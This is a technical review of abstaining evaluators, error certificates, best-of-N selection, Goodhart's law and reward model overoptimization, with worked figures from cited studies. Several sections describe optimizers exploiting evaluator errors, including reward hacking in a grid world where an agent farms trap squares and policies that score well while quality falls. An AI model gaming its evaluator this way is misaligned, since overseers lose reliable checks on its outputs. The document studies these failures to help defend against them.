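Whether a 2.5% error rate is good enough depends on how harmful a false acceptance is compared with an abstention. If it is 100 times as harmful, the 31 mistakes do as much harm as 3,100 abstentions, while abstaining on all 1,231 accepted options would have meant only 1,231. It would then be better to accept nothing or to raise the threshold. Accepting all these options is better than abstaining on them only if a false acceptance is less than about 40 times as harmful as an abstention.

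Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and the false acceptance share, and plotting one against the other gives the evaluator's trade-off curve. An evaluator that ranked every core case above every other option could accept all 2,000 core cases, a coverage of 20%, with no false acceptances. Every further acceptance would be false, so even this evaluator would have a false acceptance share of 20% if it had to accept 2,500 options.

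Geifman and El-Yaniv measured such a trade-off for VGG-16, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. They set a series of error targets and tested the resulting classifiers on held-out photographs.

| Target error among answers | Measured error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3% | 23% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 43% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 60% |
| 25% | 24.5% | 91% |

The classifier had to abstain on about three quarters of inputs to cut the error rate of its answers from 25% to 2%. The network is old, and a better one would answer more often at any given error rate.

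A classifier can make fewer errors just by answering less often, so its error rate means little without its coverage, the share of inputs it answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares abstention methods for language models at equal coverage, adjusting one method's threshold until it answers as many questions as the other.

The false acceptance share also depends on what fraction of the options are core cases. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives this from Bayes' rule. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an option is good by the ratio of the acceptance rate for good options to the rate for all others. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 4. The evaluator accepts 60% of core cases and about 0.39% of everything else, a ratio of about 155, so the odds after acceptance are about 39 to 1, which gives the 2.5% false acceptance share. If only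 1% of the options were core and the acceptance rates stayed the same, the odds would rise from 1 to 99 to about 1.6 to 1, and 39% of the acceptances would be false.

### What tells the evaluator to abstain?

None of the usual signals detects all three reasons to abstain: a vague concept, a disputed one and a missing fact.

| Signal | Vague concept | Disputed concept | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
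| Predicted probability | Yes | Yes | Only if it made the training labels vary |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | Often | Often | Sometimes, where training data are thin |
| Distance from the data | Only indirectly | Only indirectly | Yes, if the option looks unusual |
| Disagreement among human raters | Yes | Yes | Not if the raters lack it too |

The easiest signal to use for abstaining is the predicted probability, because most classifiers already produce one. It tends toward the middle where similar training examples got different labels. This happens with both vague and disputed concepts, so the probability can't be used to tell them apart. Hendrickx and colleagues call abstaining on such cases "ambiguity rejection" and abstaining on cases unlike the training data "novelty rejection". Most classifiers learn how labels depend on an option's features but not which combinations of features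 are common, so they can give a probability near 0 or 1 to an option quite unlike anything in training.

Many systems combine several probabilities into one confidence score. Abdaljalil and colleagues split each scientific claim into conditions and measure, for each critical one, the gap between the supporting and the contradicting evidence. The claim's confidence is the largest gap, in either direction, so a claim with one well-supported condition and another that barely passes will get a high score. Using the largest gap makes sense for refuting a claim, since one failed condition is enough, but the weakest condition seems a better guide for approving one.

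An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, often from different random starting points. If its members disagree about an option, the data probably don't determine the answer. But they can all learn the same mistake, such as detecting clouds instead of tanks, and then agree on the wrong answer. Ensembles are better at handling errors that come from chance in training or sampling. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. More than 80% of the instability in the verdicts came from random variation between runs. The paper's own detector, which has a certified error rate, had to abstain on 51% of cases, and a simple ensemble that answered the same share of cases did about as well.

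The evaluator can estimate how novel an option is by measuring how far it lies from its nearest training examples, or how densely the training data fill that region. It can then abstain when the distance is too large or the density too low. This would make it abstain on the absurdly fresh burrito, but not on a poisoned one that looks just like the examples. It would also abstain on some borderline cases, since unfamiliar things are more often borderline.

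Disagreement among raters comes closest to the definition of a borderline case. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on photographs that people had relabelled, and found a worse trade-off curve for the images with the noisiest labels. But raters may agree only because they all lack the same fact, as with the photographed burrito.

A designer can use several signals together and block an option if any of them gives a warning. Each added signal lowers coverage, so the designer has to check that it removes enough false acceptances to justify the loss.

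Conformal prediction separates ambiguity from novelty automatically. For each possible label, it measures how strange the new case would look with that label, compared with the labelled cases already seen. It keeps every label that doesn't make the case look too strange. With two labels, core and not core, the evaluator abstains if the method keeps both, which means that the case is ambiguous, or neither, which means that it is novel. The method can guarantee, for example, that the labels it keeps include the true one 95% of the time.

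But the error rate among the answers can be higher than 5%. Keeping both labels is always right and keeping neither is always wrong, so Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) calculate the error rate for single-label answers separately in *Classification with Reject Option*. Suppose the method keeps both labels in 60% of cases, one in 39% and neither in 1%. The cases with no label account for 1 point of the 5% total error. The other 4 points come from the single-label answers, so about 10% of those are wrong. That figure combines wrong yeses and wrong noes, so the share of yeses that are wrong could be higher still.

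### A certificate from labelled data

A designer can also get a guarantee without trusting any of these signals. Fix the evaluator and its threshold, draw new options from the reference distribution, and have reliable judges check the ones it accepts. If the true false acceptance share were $\alpha$, the chance of finding no errors among $m$ accepted options would be $(1-\alpha)^m$. If it were larger than $\alpha$, the chance would be smaller still. So when the judges find no errors, the designer can say with confidence $1-\delta$ that the share is at most $\alpha$, provided that

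$$(1-\alpha)^m\le\delta,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the false acceptance share is at most 1% takes 299 accepted options without an error. At 12.3% coverage, the designer would have to draw about 2,400 options to get 299 acceptances, though judges need to check only the accepted ones. The evaluator in the example would almost certainly fail this test, because with a false acceptance share of 2.5%, its chance of making 299 acceptances without an error is about 1 in 2,000.

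One error needn't end the attempt. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a more general formula that allows for errors in the sample. If the judges find $k$ errors among $m$ accepted options, the upper limit on the share is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}b^j(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta .$$

With one error, the designer needs 473 accepted options instead of 299 to certify the same 1% limit. With the example's 31 errors in 1,231, the limit is about 3.4%.

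The threshold must not depend on the test results unless the guarantee corrects for the search, because someone who tries many thresholds will eventually find one that looks good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm searches about $\log_2 n$ thresholds on a labelled set of size $n$, and divides $\delta$, the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, among them. With 5,000 labelled cases that makes 13 thresholds, and certifying an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence then takes 554 accepted cases with no errors. On CIFAR-10, an easier set of photographs with ten categories, a network that was right 93.5% of the time when it had to answer everything got below 1% error by answering 79% of cases.

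Very small error rates take far more checking to establish. To show, again with 95% confidence, that at most one in a million accepted options is bad, judges would have to check about three million of them and find no errors. At one minute each, that would take one person about 25 years of full-time work. The judges would also have to be more reliable than the evaluator. If they wrongly rejected one in every thousand good options, they would report about 3,000 errors that aren't there, though overlooking one in every thousand bad options may not matter much.

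### An average, not a promise about each option

The certificate needs no assumption about how the evaluator works or the shape of the reference distribution, but it does assume that later options come from that same distribution. When Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on corrupted photographs, or on tissue images from a different hospital, abstention separated easy cases from hard ones less well, and the classifiers were confidently wrong more often. A certificate from the original data would not have covered those errors.

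Even on the reference distribution, the certificate limits only an average, so the evaluator can still be wrong about every case of a rare kind. Suppose that one accepted option in 1,000 is a truck mounted as a war memorial, that the evaluator wrongly accepts every such truck, and that it makes no other mistakes. Its false acceptance share is 0.1%, so a certificate that the share is at most 1% would be correct. A sample of 299 accepted options has a 74% chance of containing no memorial, in which case the evaluator would pass the test without an error.

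This hardly matters to someone who takes accepted options without selecting among them, because they will meet a memorial once in 1,000 acceptances. But the certificate does not limit how often someone who has a reason to prefer memorials will meet one.

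## What happens to the error rate when a planner picks the best of many accepted options?

Suppose that one in every 1,000 accepted options is a truck mounted as a war memorial, and that these trucks have a higher payoff than any ordinary vehicle. A planner that picks the highest-payoff option from $N$ accepted ones will then choose a memorial if there is at least one among them, which has probability $1-0.999^N$. This probability is 63% for 1,000 options and 95% for 3,000, although the evaluator's error rate hasn't changed.

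Machine-learning researchers call this kind of search best-of-N. It is a convenient model of optimization pressure because raising $N$ increases the pressure and changes nothing else.

### From the average to the tail

Most errors won't beat every core case, but they don't have to. The evaluator in the earlier worked example had a false acceptance share of 2.5%. Suppose that the payoffs of its accepted core cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that those of its false acceptances have mean 2 and the same standard deviation. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted option with payoff $y$ is false are

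$$\frac{0.025}{0.975}\cdot\frac{e^{-(y-2)^2/2}}{e^{-y^2/2}}\approx 0.026\,e^{2y-2}.$$

Each extra unit of payoff multiplies the odds that an accepted option is false by about 7.4. About 16% of accepted options with a payoff of 2 are false, compared with 58% at a payoff of 3 and 91% at 4. A planner that takes the best of 10 accepted options therefore picks a false one about 16% of the time. The figure is about 53% with 100 options and about 88% with 1,000.

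If the evaluator's false acceptance share were 0.25% instead of 2.5%, half the accepted options with a payoff of 4 would still be false. This tenfold cut in errors would raise the payoff at which half the accepted options are false by only about 1.2 units.

The result depends on how the payoffs of false acceptances compare with those of core cases. If the two have the same distribution, a high payoff doesn't help distinguish them, and the share of false acceptances stays at 2.5% however long the planner searches. If false acceptances have a lower mean payoff and the same spread, searching lowers their share. The table gives the share of accepted options that are false at each payoff, under four assumptions about the payoffs of false acceptances. The payoffs of core cases have mean 0 and standard deviation (SD) 1 throughout.

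| Payoff | Mean 2, SD 1 | Mean 0, SD 1 | Mean −2, SD 1 | Mean −1, SD 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 16% | 2.5% | 0.006% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 58% | 2.5% | 0.0009% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 91% | 2.5% | 0.0001% | 16% |
| 5 | 99% | 2.5% | 0.00002% | 61% |

In the last column, false acceptances have lower payoffs on average, but their payoffs vary more. As a result, a moderate search looks safer than no search, but a long one does not. Someone who tested the system with a weak planner would see the error rate fall and might conclude that more search would be even better.

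Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze this pattern for language models that generate many answers to a problem and keep the one with the highest score from a reward model, a second model trained to rate answers. They treat the choice as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring incorrect one. With normal distributions, the group with the larger spread wins in the end, whatever the averages, and the averages matter in the long run only if the spreads are equal. If correct answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong ones have a lower mean $\mu_w$ and a larger standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the best wrong answer catches up at roughly

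$$n^\star=e^{d^2/2},\qquad\text{where}\quad d=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}.$$

For the last column of the table, the formula gives about 7 options, which is far too few because it leaves out how rare false acceptances are. The paper's fuller equation includes the size of each group and puts the crossing at about 45,000 options.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, and in some settings accuracy rose with $N$ and then fell. So the combination in the last column occurs in practice, at least for scores from reward models.

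### Why leaving the concept often pays

A concept's requirements limit which options the planner can choose. When the evaluator wrongly accepts options that don't meet those requirements, the planner has more to choose from. If the planner is minimizing cost, the cheapest accepted option can't cost more than the cheapest accepted core case, because core cases are among the accepted options. For example, a burrito is cheaper to make without fresh meat, and the planner can choose that burrito if the evaluator fails to detect that the fresh meat is missing.

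*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that formalizes a more general version of this. When an AI system uses its resources optimally, the result can be catastrophic if its goal omits some of what people care about. An evaluator that overlooks a requirement has much the same effect as omitting it from the goal.

False acceptances don't always have higher payoffs. If a screwdriver's payoff is the number of screws it drives before it breaks, the tiny screwdriver has a very low payoff, and the planner avoids it without any help from the evaluator. The payoff can also be unrelated to the evaluator's mistakes, as it might be if the planner preferred the burritos it could deliver soonest. False acceptances gain an advantage when meeting the requirement lowers the payoff. Rewarding low price, speed or quantity is therefore worrying, because most requirements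 take money, time or material to meet.

A designer can investigate by having people check the accepted options with the highest payoffs, but an ordinary test sample contains few of them. With the payoffs in the table's first case, a sample of 1,231 accepted options would contain, on average, six or seven with a payoff above 3 and fewer than one above 4. A planner that searches far beyond the test sample will choose from a payoff range where the designer has almost no labels.

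### Random choice and top-score choice

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives exact formulas for two ways of using an imperfect evaluator. Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly generated candidate is correct, $\tau$ the probability that the evaluator accepts a correct candidate, and $f$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A candidate is then both accepted and correct with probability $a=\tau p$, and the evaluator accepts it, rightly or wrongly, with probability $s=a+f(1-p)$. If the system generates $N$ independent candidates and picks at random among the accepted ones, it ends up with a correct candidate with probability

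$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

The bracket is the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one candidate, and $a/s$ is its precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct. In the running example, where "correct" means that an option is a core case, $a=0.12$ and $s=0.1231$. The system succeeds 12% of the time with one candidate, 71% with ten and 97.3% with fifty, and its success rate can't exceed the precision, 97.5%. Generating more candidates makes it less likely that the evaluator rejects them all, but doesn't change how often an accepted option is incorrect.

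Choosing the top score works differently. Let $Y$ be the score of a random correct candidate and $H(y)$ the probability that a random candidate scores at most $y$. The chance that the winner is correct is

$$P_N=N\,p\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[H(Y)^{N-1}\right],$$

since any of the $N$ candidates might be the winner, and to win it has to outscore the other $N-1$. Now let $g_c(y)$ and $g_w(y)$ be the densities of the scores of correct and wrong candidates. The precision at one particular score is

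$$\eta(y)=\frac{p\,g_c(y)}{p\,g_c(y)+(1-p)\,g_w(y)}.$$

As $N$ grows, $P_N$ converges to the limit of $\eta(y)$ at the top of the score range, if that limit exists. The average precision $a/s$ does not affect this limit. The proof works for any numerical score, so it also covers a planner that ranks accepted options by payoff. In that case, $p$ is the share of accepted options that are core, which is 97.5%. As $N$ grows, the planner's success rate in the four cases of the table approaches 0%, 97.5%, 100% and 0%.

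With real scores, picking the top-scoring answer can be more or less accurate than relying on a judge's approval. Iyengar used a score that combines many weak verifiers and compared the top-scoring answers with those that AI judges approved. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, the top-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for answers the judges approved. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when using a single judge's verdict.

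The success of the best of many attempts is also hard to forecast. For software-repair agents, Iyengar's model overestimated the success of the best of 16 attempts by 2.4 points when it used the observed tails of the score distribution, and underestimated it by 7.4 points when it used the tails of a normal distribution.

The formulas also show why a planner shouldn't trust an acceptance that it found only after a very long search. If only one option in 1,000 is core and the running example's evaluator keeps its acceptance rates, it accepts about one option in 220, and 87% of those acceptances are false. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this effect for mathematical reasoning. The researchers grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before a checker accepted an answer, then had people re-examine the accepted answers. The share of false positives among these answers was larger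 for problems that had taken more attempts.

Checker errors greatly reduce accuracy even when they have nothing to do with an answer's content. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) took 32 sampled answers to each of 512 school mathematics questions and flipped a perfect checker's verdicts at random. Best-of-32 accuracy fell from 77% with no flips to 53% with 10% of verdicts flipped and 29% with 30% flipped. With 10% flipped, the random-choice formula would give about 70% if every question were equally hard. The measured accuracy is lower because hard questions have few correct answers and many wrong ones, so more of their accepted answers are wrong.

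Iyengar's study shows that a model can generate correct answers far more often than a selection method picks them. With thousands of attempts, a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems on the MATH benchmark. Majority voting, which submits the most common answer, stayed near 43% correct.

These calculations all assume that candidates are independent and that $f$ is fixed, but a better planner may change $f$. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs written by 17 models passed a fixed set of tests. The rate rose almost perfectly in step with the models' ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's wrong programs are presumably closer to right, so simple tests miss their errors. An error rate measured with one planner is therefore a poor guide to the rate with a more capable one, and the designer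 has to measure it again after every change of planner.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

An obvious remedy is to require several evaluators to accept an option. How well this works depends on whether they make different mistakes. Iyengar looked at how eight AI judges rated 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. On average, a judge accepted 51% of the answers. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the answers would have been accepted by at least six of them, but the actual figure was a third.

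Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly drawn judge, raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. This lowered precision, because false acceptances rose by a larger factor (1.05) than true ones (1.03), but the effect on final accuracy was negligible. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same vote cut false acceptances by a quarter and improved final accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

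Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap directly. Nine language models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, saying whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

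independent votes. With $k=9$ and $\bar\phi=0.39$ that is 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would take it past 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time instead of the 99.99% that independence would imply. A third of the pairs came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of these errors are probably borderline cases.

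For a planner, the errors that matter are those all the judges share. Requiring unanimity removes the mistakes that only some judges make, but leaves a smaller group of options that every judge wrongly accepts. If those options score higher on the planner's objective than core cases do, a long enough search still favors them.

Errors that vary at random from one verdict to the next are much easier to deal with, as long as the designer doesn't let the planner retry rejected options. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a bad option with a 1/4 chance of acceptance on each try. Three independent tries give it a 37/64 chance (58%) of being accepted at least once. The remedy is to take the majority of many fresh verdicts on each option. If no bad option has more than a 1/3 chance of acceptance per verdict, and the run makes at most $M$ selections, then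 $18\ln(M/\delta)$ verdicts per selection keep the chance of any false selection below $\delta$. For 1,000 selections and a 1% risk, that is a little over 200 verdicts per selection. The bound doesn't cover bad options that most of the judges accept every time.

### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

Decision analysts studied a closely related problem before AI researchers did. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers someone who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the winner's tends to be too high, because an overestimate makes an alternative more likely to win. If three alternatives are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the winning estimate averages 0.85. With thirty alternatives, it averages about 2. This gap between estimate and true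 value shrinks when the true values lie further apart (confirmed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, 2007), because the best alternative is then more likely to have the highest estimate.

Good statistical practice doesn't remove the effect. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that a chosen policy can appear to bring large benefits that aren't real, even when the model is accurate and calibrated, the data come from random assignment, and the evaluation uses separate samples.

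The best-known name for such failures is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several mechanisms, two of which require only selection. In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise, which is the optimizer's curse. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases so unlike the familiar ones that the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

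The worked example with a mean of 2 is closer to the regressional kind, because every payoff comes from the same two known distributions. An evaluator given those distributions could count a very high payoff as evidence that an option is not core. To accept only options that are at least 99% likely to be core, it would have to refuse everything with a payoff above about 0.5. That would keep the error rate low, but the planner would then gain very little by searching.

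Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, recommend the same kind of Bayesian correction for regressional Goodhart, but note that it is only as good as the prior, which is the evaluator's initial assumptions about what options there are. They doubt that any prior can anticipate the problems with proposals that a search has optimized to look good under that prior. This is the main danger of extremal Goodhart for an evaluator.

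Here too, the harm from selection depends on the tails of the distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy. If $G$ and $\xi$ are normal and independent, selecting for $M$ keeps improving $G$. If $\xi$ has a heavy tail, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible, strong selection mostly finds huge errors. As a rough guide for heavy-tailed cases, they suggest that selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.99, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

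*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. It defines the possible outcomes by what happens to the goal as selection on the measure grows without limit.

| Outcome | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|
| Benign | It approaches its maximum, although its correlation with the measure fades to zero |
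| Weak | Its expected value stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | It falls to its minimum |

They prove that the outcome is benign when the goal and discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. They also construct a case where the outcome is strong, because the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to come with low values of the goal. For the planner, the measure is the payoff and the goal is to choose a core case. The outcome is strong if false acceptances have a mean payoff of 2, weak if they have the same payoffs as core cases, and benign if their payoffs are lower on average but vary by the same amount.

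*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that the strong version is the plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can tell in advance where more optimization starts to do harm. It supports the first claim by arguing that the conditions for a better outcome are narrow, which is a reason for caution but doesn't establish how often those conditions hold. The second claim is too sweeping for simple searches. Yano and colleagues estimated the point where harm starts from the scores, without correctness labels, and stopping there improved accuracy on the problems where further sampling did harm. They could do this because they had at least 32 scored answers from a fixed generator and the scores separated fairly well into two groups. There is no such data when a planner moves on to kinds of options nobody has sampled.

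## What have experiments found when outputs are optimized against an evaluator that can abstain?

In the most direct test, Balaji (2026, *Certified by Abstention*) certified an evaluator on ordinary outputs and then used its scores to pick the best of up to 32 outputs. In most cases, the error rate among accepted outputs rose above the certified limit.

The outputs were reasoning traces, which are step-by-step solutions written by a language model. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and the models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, each with about 4 billion parameters. The evaluator scored each trace and accepted those that scored above a threshold. Balaji compared several kinds of score. One came from a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. Another, called confidence, came from the probabilities the model gave to its own words.

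1. Sample at least 32 traces for each problem, with 149 problems for Qwen3.5-4B and 243 for Qwen3-4B.
2. Split the problems in half at random. On the first half, take one trace per problem and look for a threshold that certifies the error rate among accepted traces as no higher than a target.
3. If no threshold qualifies, issue no certificate and accept nothing.
4. On the second half, keep the highest-scoring of $n$ traces for each problem, and accept it if it clears the threshold.
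5. Repeat with 1,000 random splits.

The targets were lenient because they equaled each model's usual error rate on such problems, 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B. The table gives the error rate among accepted traces divided by the target, so a figure above 1 misses the target.

| Model and score | Splits with a certificate | One trace | Best of 8 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 5% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |
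| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 9% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 3% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 14% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

The certificates and thresholds were the same for every $n$, so the rise comes from selection. In the worst case, about 15% of accepted traces were wrong, compared with 11% of randomly drawn traces.

One likely reason is that the best of 32 traces will usually clear the threshold, so the error rate depends mostly on whether the highest-scoring traces are right. If half of all traces clear the threshold and their scores are independent, the chance that none of 32 does is less than one in four billion. The real chance is higher because scores for the same problem aren't independent.

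The probe on Qwen3.5-4B passed this test, and picking by its score also made the answers more accurate. It was the best of the four scores at ranking traces overall, scoring a random correct trace above a random wrong one 82% of the time. But overall ranking doesn't explain the other three results. The probe on Qwen3-4B ranked traces better than that model's confidence score did (71% against 66%), yet the probe's error rate rose much more. This fits the best-of-N formula, in which the outcome of a long search depends on precision at the very top of the score range.

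### How a valid certificate can be wrong most of the time

Balaji's certificates are of the kind that Geifman and El-Yaniv used. The procedure may break its limit with probability at most $\delta$, here 10%, over random draws of the calibration data. A draw that yields no certificate counts as a success, because an evaluator that accepts nothing makes no false acceptances. If the procedure issues a certificate with probability $P$, the guarantee therefore implies only that

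$$\Pr(\text{limit broken}\mid\text{certificate issued})\le\min\{1,\;\delta/P\}.$$

Balaji calls this "validity by abstention". An extreme example is a procedure that ignores the data, accepts everything 10% of the time and otherwise accepts nothing. It satisfies the guarantee even if every certificate it issues is wrong. In three of the four cases in the table, $P$ was below 10%, so under the formula every issued certificate could also be wrong. In the remaining case, the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, up to 74% could be wrong.

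Simulations with known error rates show that this can happen without any selection. In one setting, the procedure issued a certificate in 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those certificates were wrong, so less than 0.3% of all draws were failures. The wrong certificates typically missed their target by only 4–12% before selection made them worse.

Certificates are rare because they require a lot of data. With 20 candidate thresholds, certifying a 10% error rate requires at least 51 accepted traces with no errors. For Qwen3-8B, Balaji had 74 calibration problems with about seven errors, and a certificate required that none of those errors be among the 58 top-scoring traces. Balaji also developed a procedure that fixes the thresholds and the order of testing before looking at the calibration data. Across seven models and three scores, with a target of three quarters of the usual error rate, this procedure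 issued certificates in 28% of draws instead of 10%.

In the best-of-32 test, the share of all splits that broke the limit never exceeded 5.6%, well within the permitted 10%, because most splits accepted nothing. Someone who looked only at this share would again wrongly conclude that the guarantee had survived selection. An operator needs to know how often the procedure issues a certificate and how often the issued certificates are wrong.

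### Recalibrating after selection

Calibrating on the kind of output that the system will produce can restore the guarantee. Balaji did this by choosing the calibration traces with the same best-of-$n$ rule. The certificate is then valid for every $n$, but at $n=32$ the evaluator accepted almost nothing in three of the four cases (average coverage of 0.5% or less). The exception was again the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, whose coverage rose from 9% to 22% because selection had made that model's answers more accurate than the target required.

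Changing the task has a similar effect to selection. Balaji applied certificates from GSM8K to other sets of questions, in 72 combinations of model, task and score. The error rate among accepted traces exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 combinations where the new task's overall error rate was above the target, and in none of the 27 where it was below. The error rate among accepted traces was typically 94% of the new task's overall error rate, so abstention barely reduced errors.

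The selection results are from two small models, and only 3–14% of splits contributed to each row of the table. Both halves of each split also came from the same small pool of problems. A certificate is more likely when the first half happens to contain few errors, which leaves more errors for the second half. This raises the figures for every $n$ but doesn't explain why they grow with $n$.

Two features of the test matter more for the planner-evaluator design. First, the test selected outputs by the evaluator's own score, which made the evaluator a target, whereas the design uses it as a filter. Second, the test had no borderline cases, because an answer to an arithmetic problem is either right or wrong. The test therefore shows how well abstention works when the evaluator fails to detect errors, but not when concepts are vague.

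### Doubt as a penalty

Most related experiments use reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) gives the standard account of what goes wrong. As a system optimizes harder against a reward model, the quality of its outputs first improves and then declines, even though their scores keep rising.

Coste and colleagues (2023) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce overoptimization with ensembles of reward models, since a system can lower an output's score when the members disagree about it. According to Afrin and Shihab's *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles often reduced overoptimization, especially if their members already differed before the final stage of training, but optimization could still exploit errors that all members shared. In an earlier study by Gleave and Irving (2022), an ensemble's estimated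 uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual errors.

Pessimism means giving doubtful outputs a lower score. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes ensembles as the usual way to implement it. Pessimism is weaker than abstention because the system always produces an output, and a doubtful one can still be chosen if its reward is high enough.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a pessimistic form of best-of-N. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so its error $\alpha(y)$ can serve as a measure of how unfamiliar an answer $y$ is. The system then picks the answer with the highest value of

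$$\hat r(y)-\lambda\,\alpha(y),$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model supplied up to 512 answers to each question. The network learned only from GSM8K answers, so MATH-500 is a harder test for it, and BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, takes it outside mathematics. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N=512$.

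| Questions | Reward model only | Reward model and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, where the reward model was unreliable, using the penalty alone worked better than combining it with the reward model's scores. Using the penalty alone means choosing the most familiar-looking of the 512 answers, which is close to aiming for a typical case.

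Familiarity partly depended on following the required format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer didn't follow the format instructions, which probably made it easy to detect. A wrong answer in the usual format would look more familiar.

Larger versions of the network predicted the features more accurately but were worse at detecting unusual answers, because they had learned to predict the features of those answers too. In all these tests, the penalty affected only the selection among answers the model had already generated. The experiment didn't test an optimizer trained against the combined score, which could learn to write wrong answers whose features the network predicts accurately.

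### Discounting doubtful rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, applied pessimism to this kind of learning and reported up to 93.7% fewer exploitative outcomes. The agent estimates the value $\mu$ of each action with an ensemble of five learners. It also receives reward ratings from three simulated annotators. With the settings used in the experiments, it chooses the action that maximizes

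$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h},$$

where $\sigma_m$ measures disagreement in the ensemble and $\sigma_h$ disagreement among the annotators.

The main result comes from small grid worlds, in which an agent moves from square to square. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal, but it also earns 4 points each time it visits a "trap" square, which the designer doesn't want it to do. On a 10-by-10 grid, DQN, a standard learning method, visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, whereas the discounting agent visited them 274 times. The main comparison also includes CQL, CPO and TRPO, which make learning more cautious in other ways, but none of them reduced trap visits. Singha compared the discounting method with two others that use ensemble disagreement, but only in a separate simulation, where the discounting method triggered 92% fewer exploits than one of them, EDAC.

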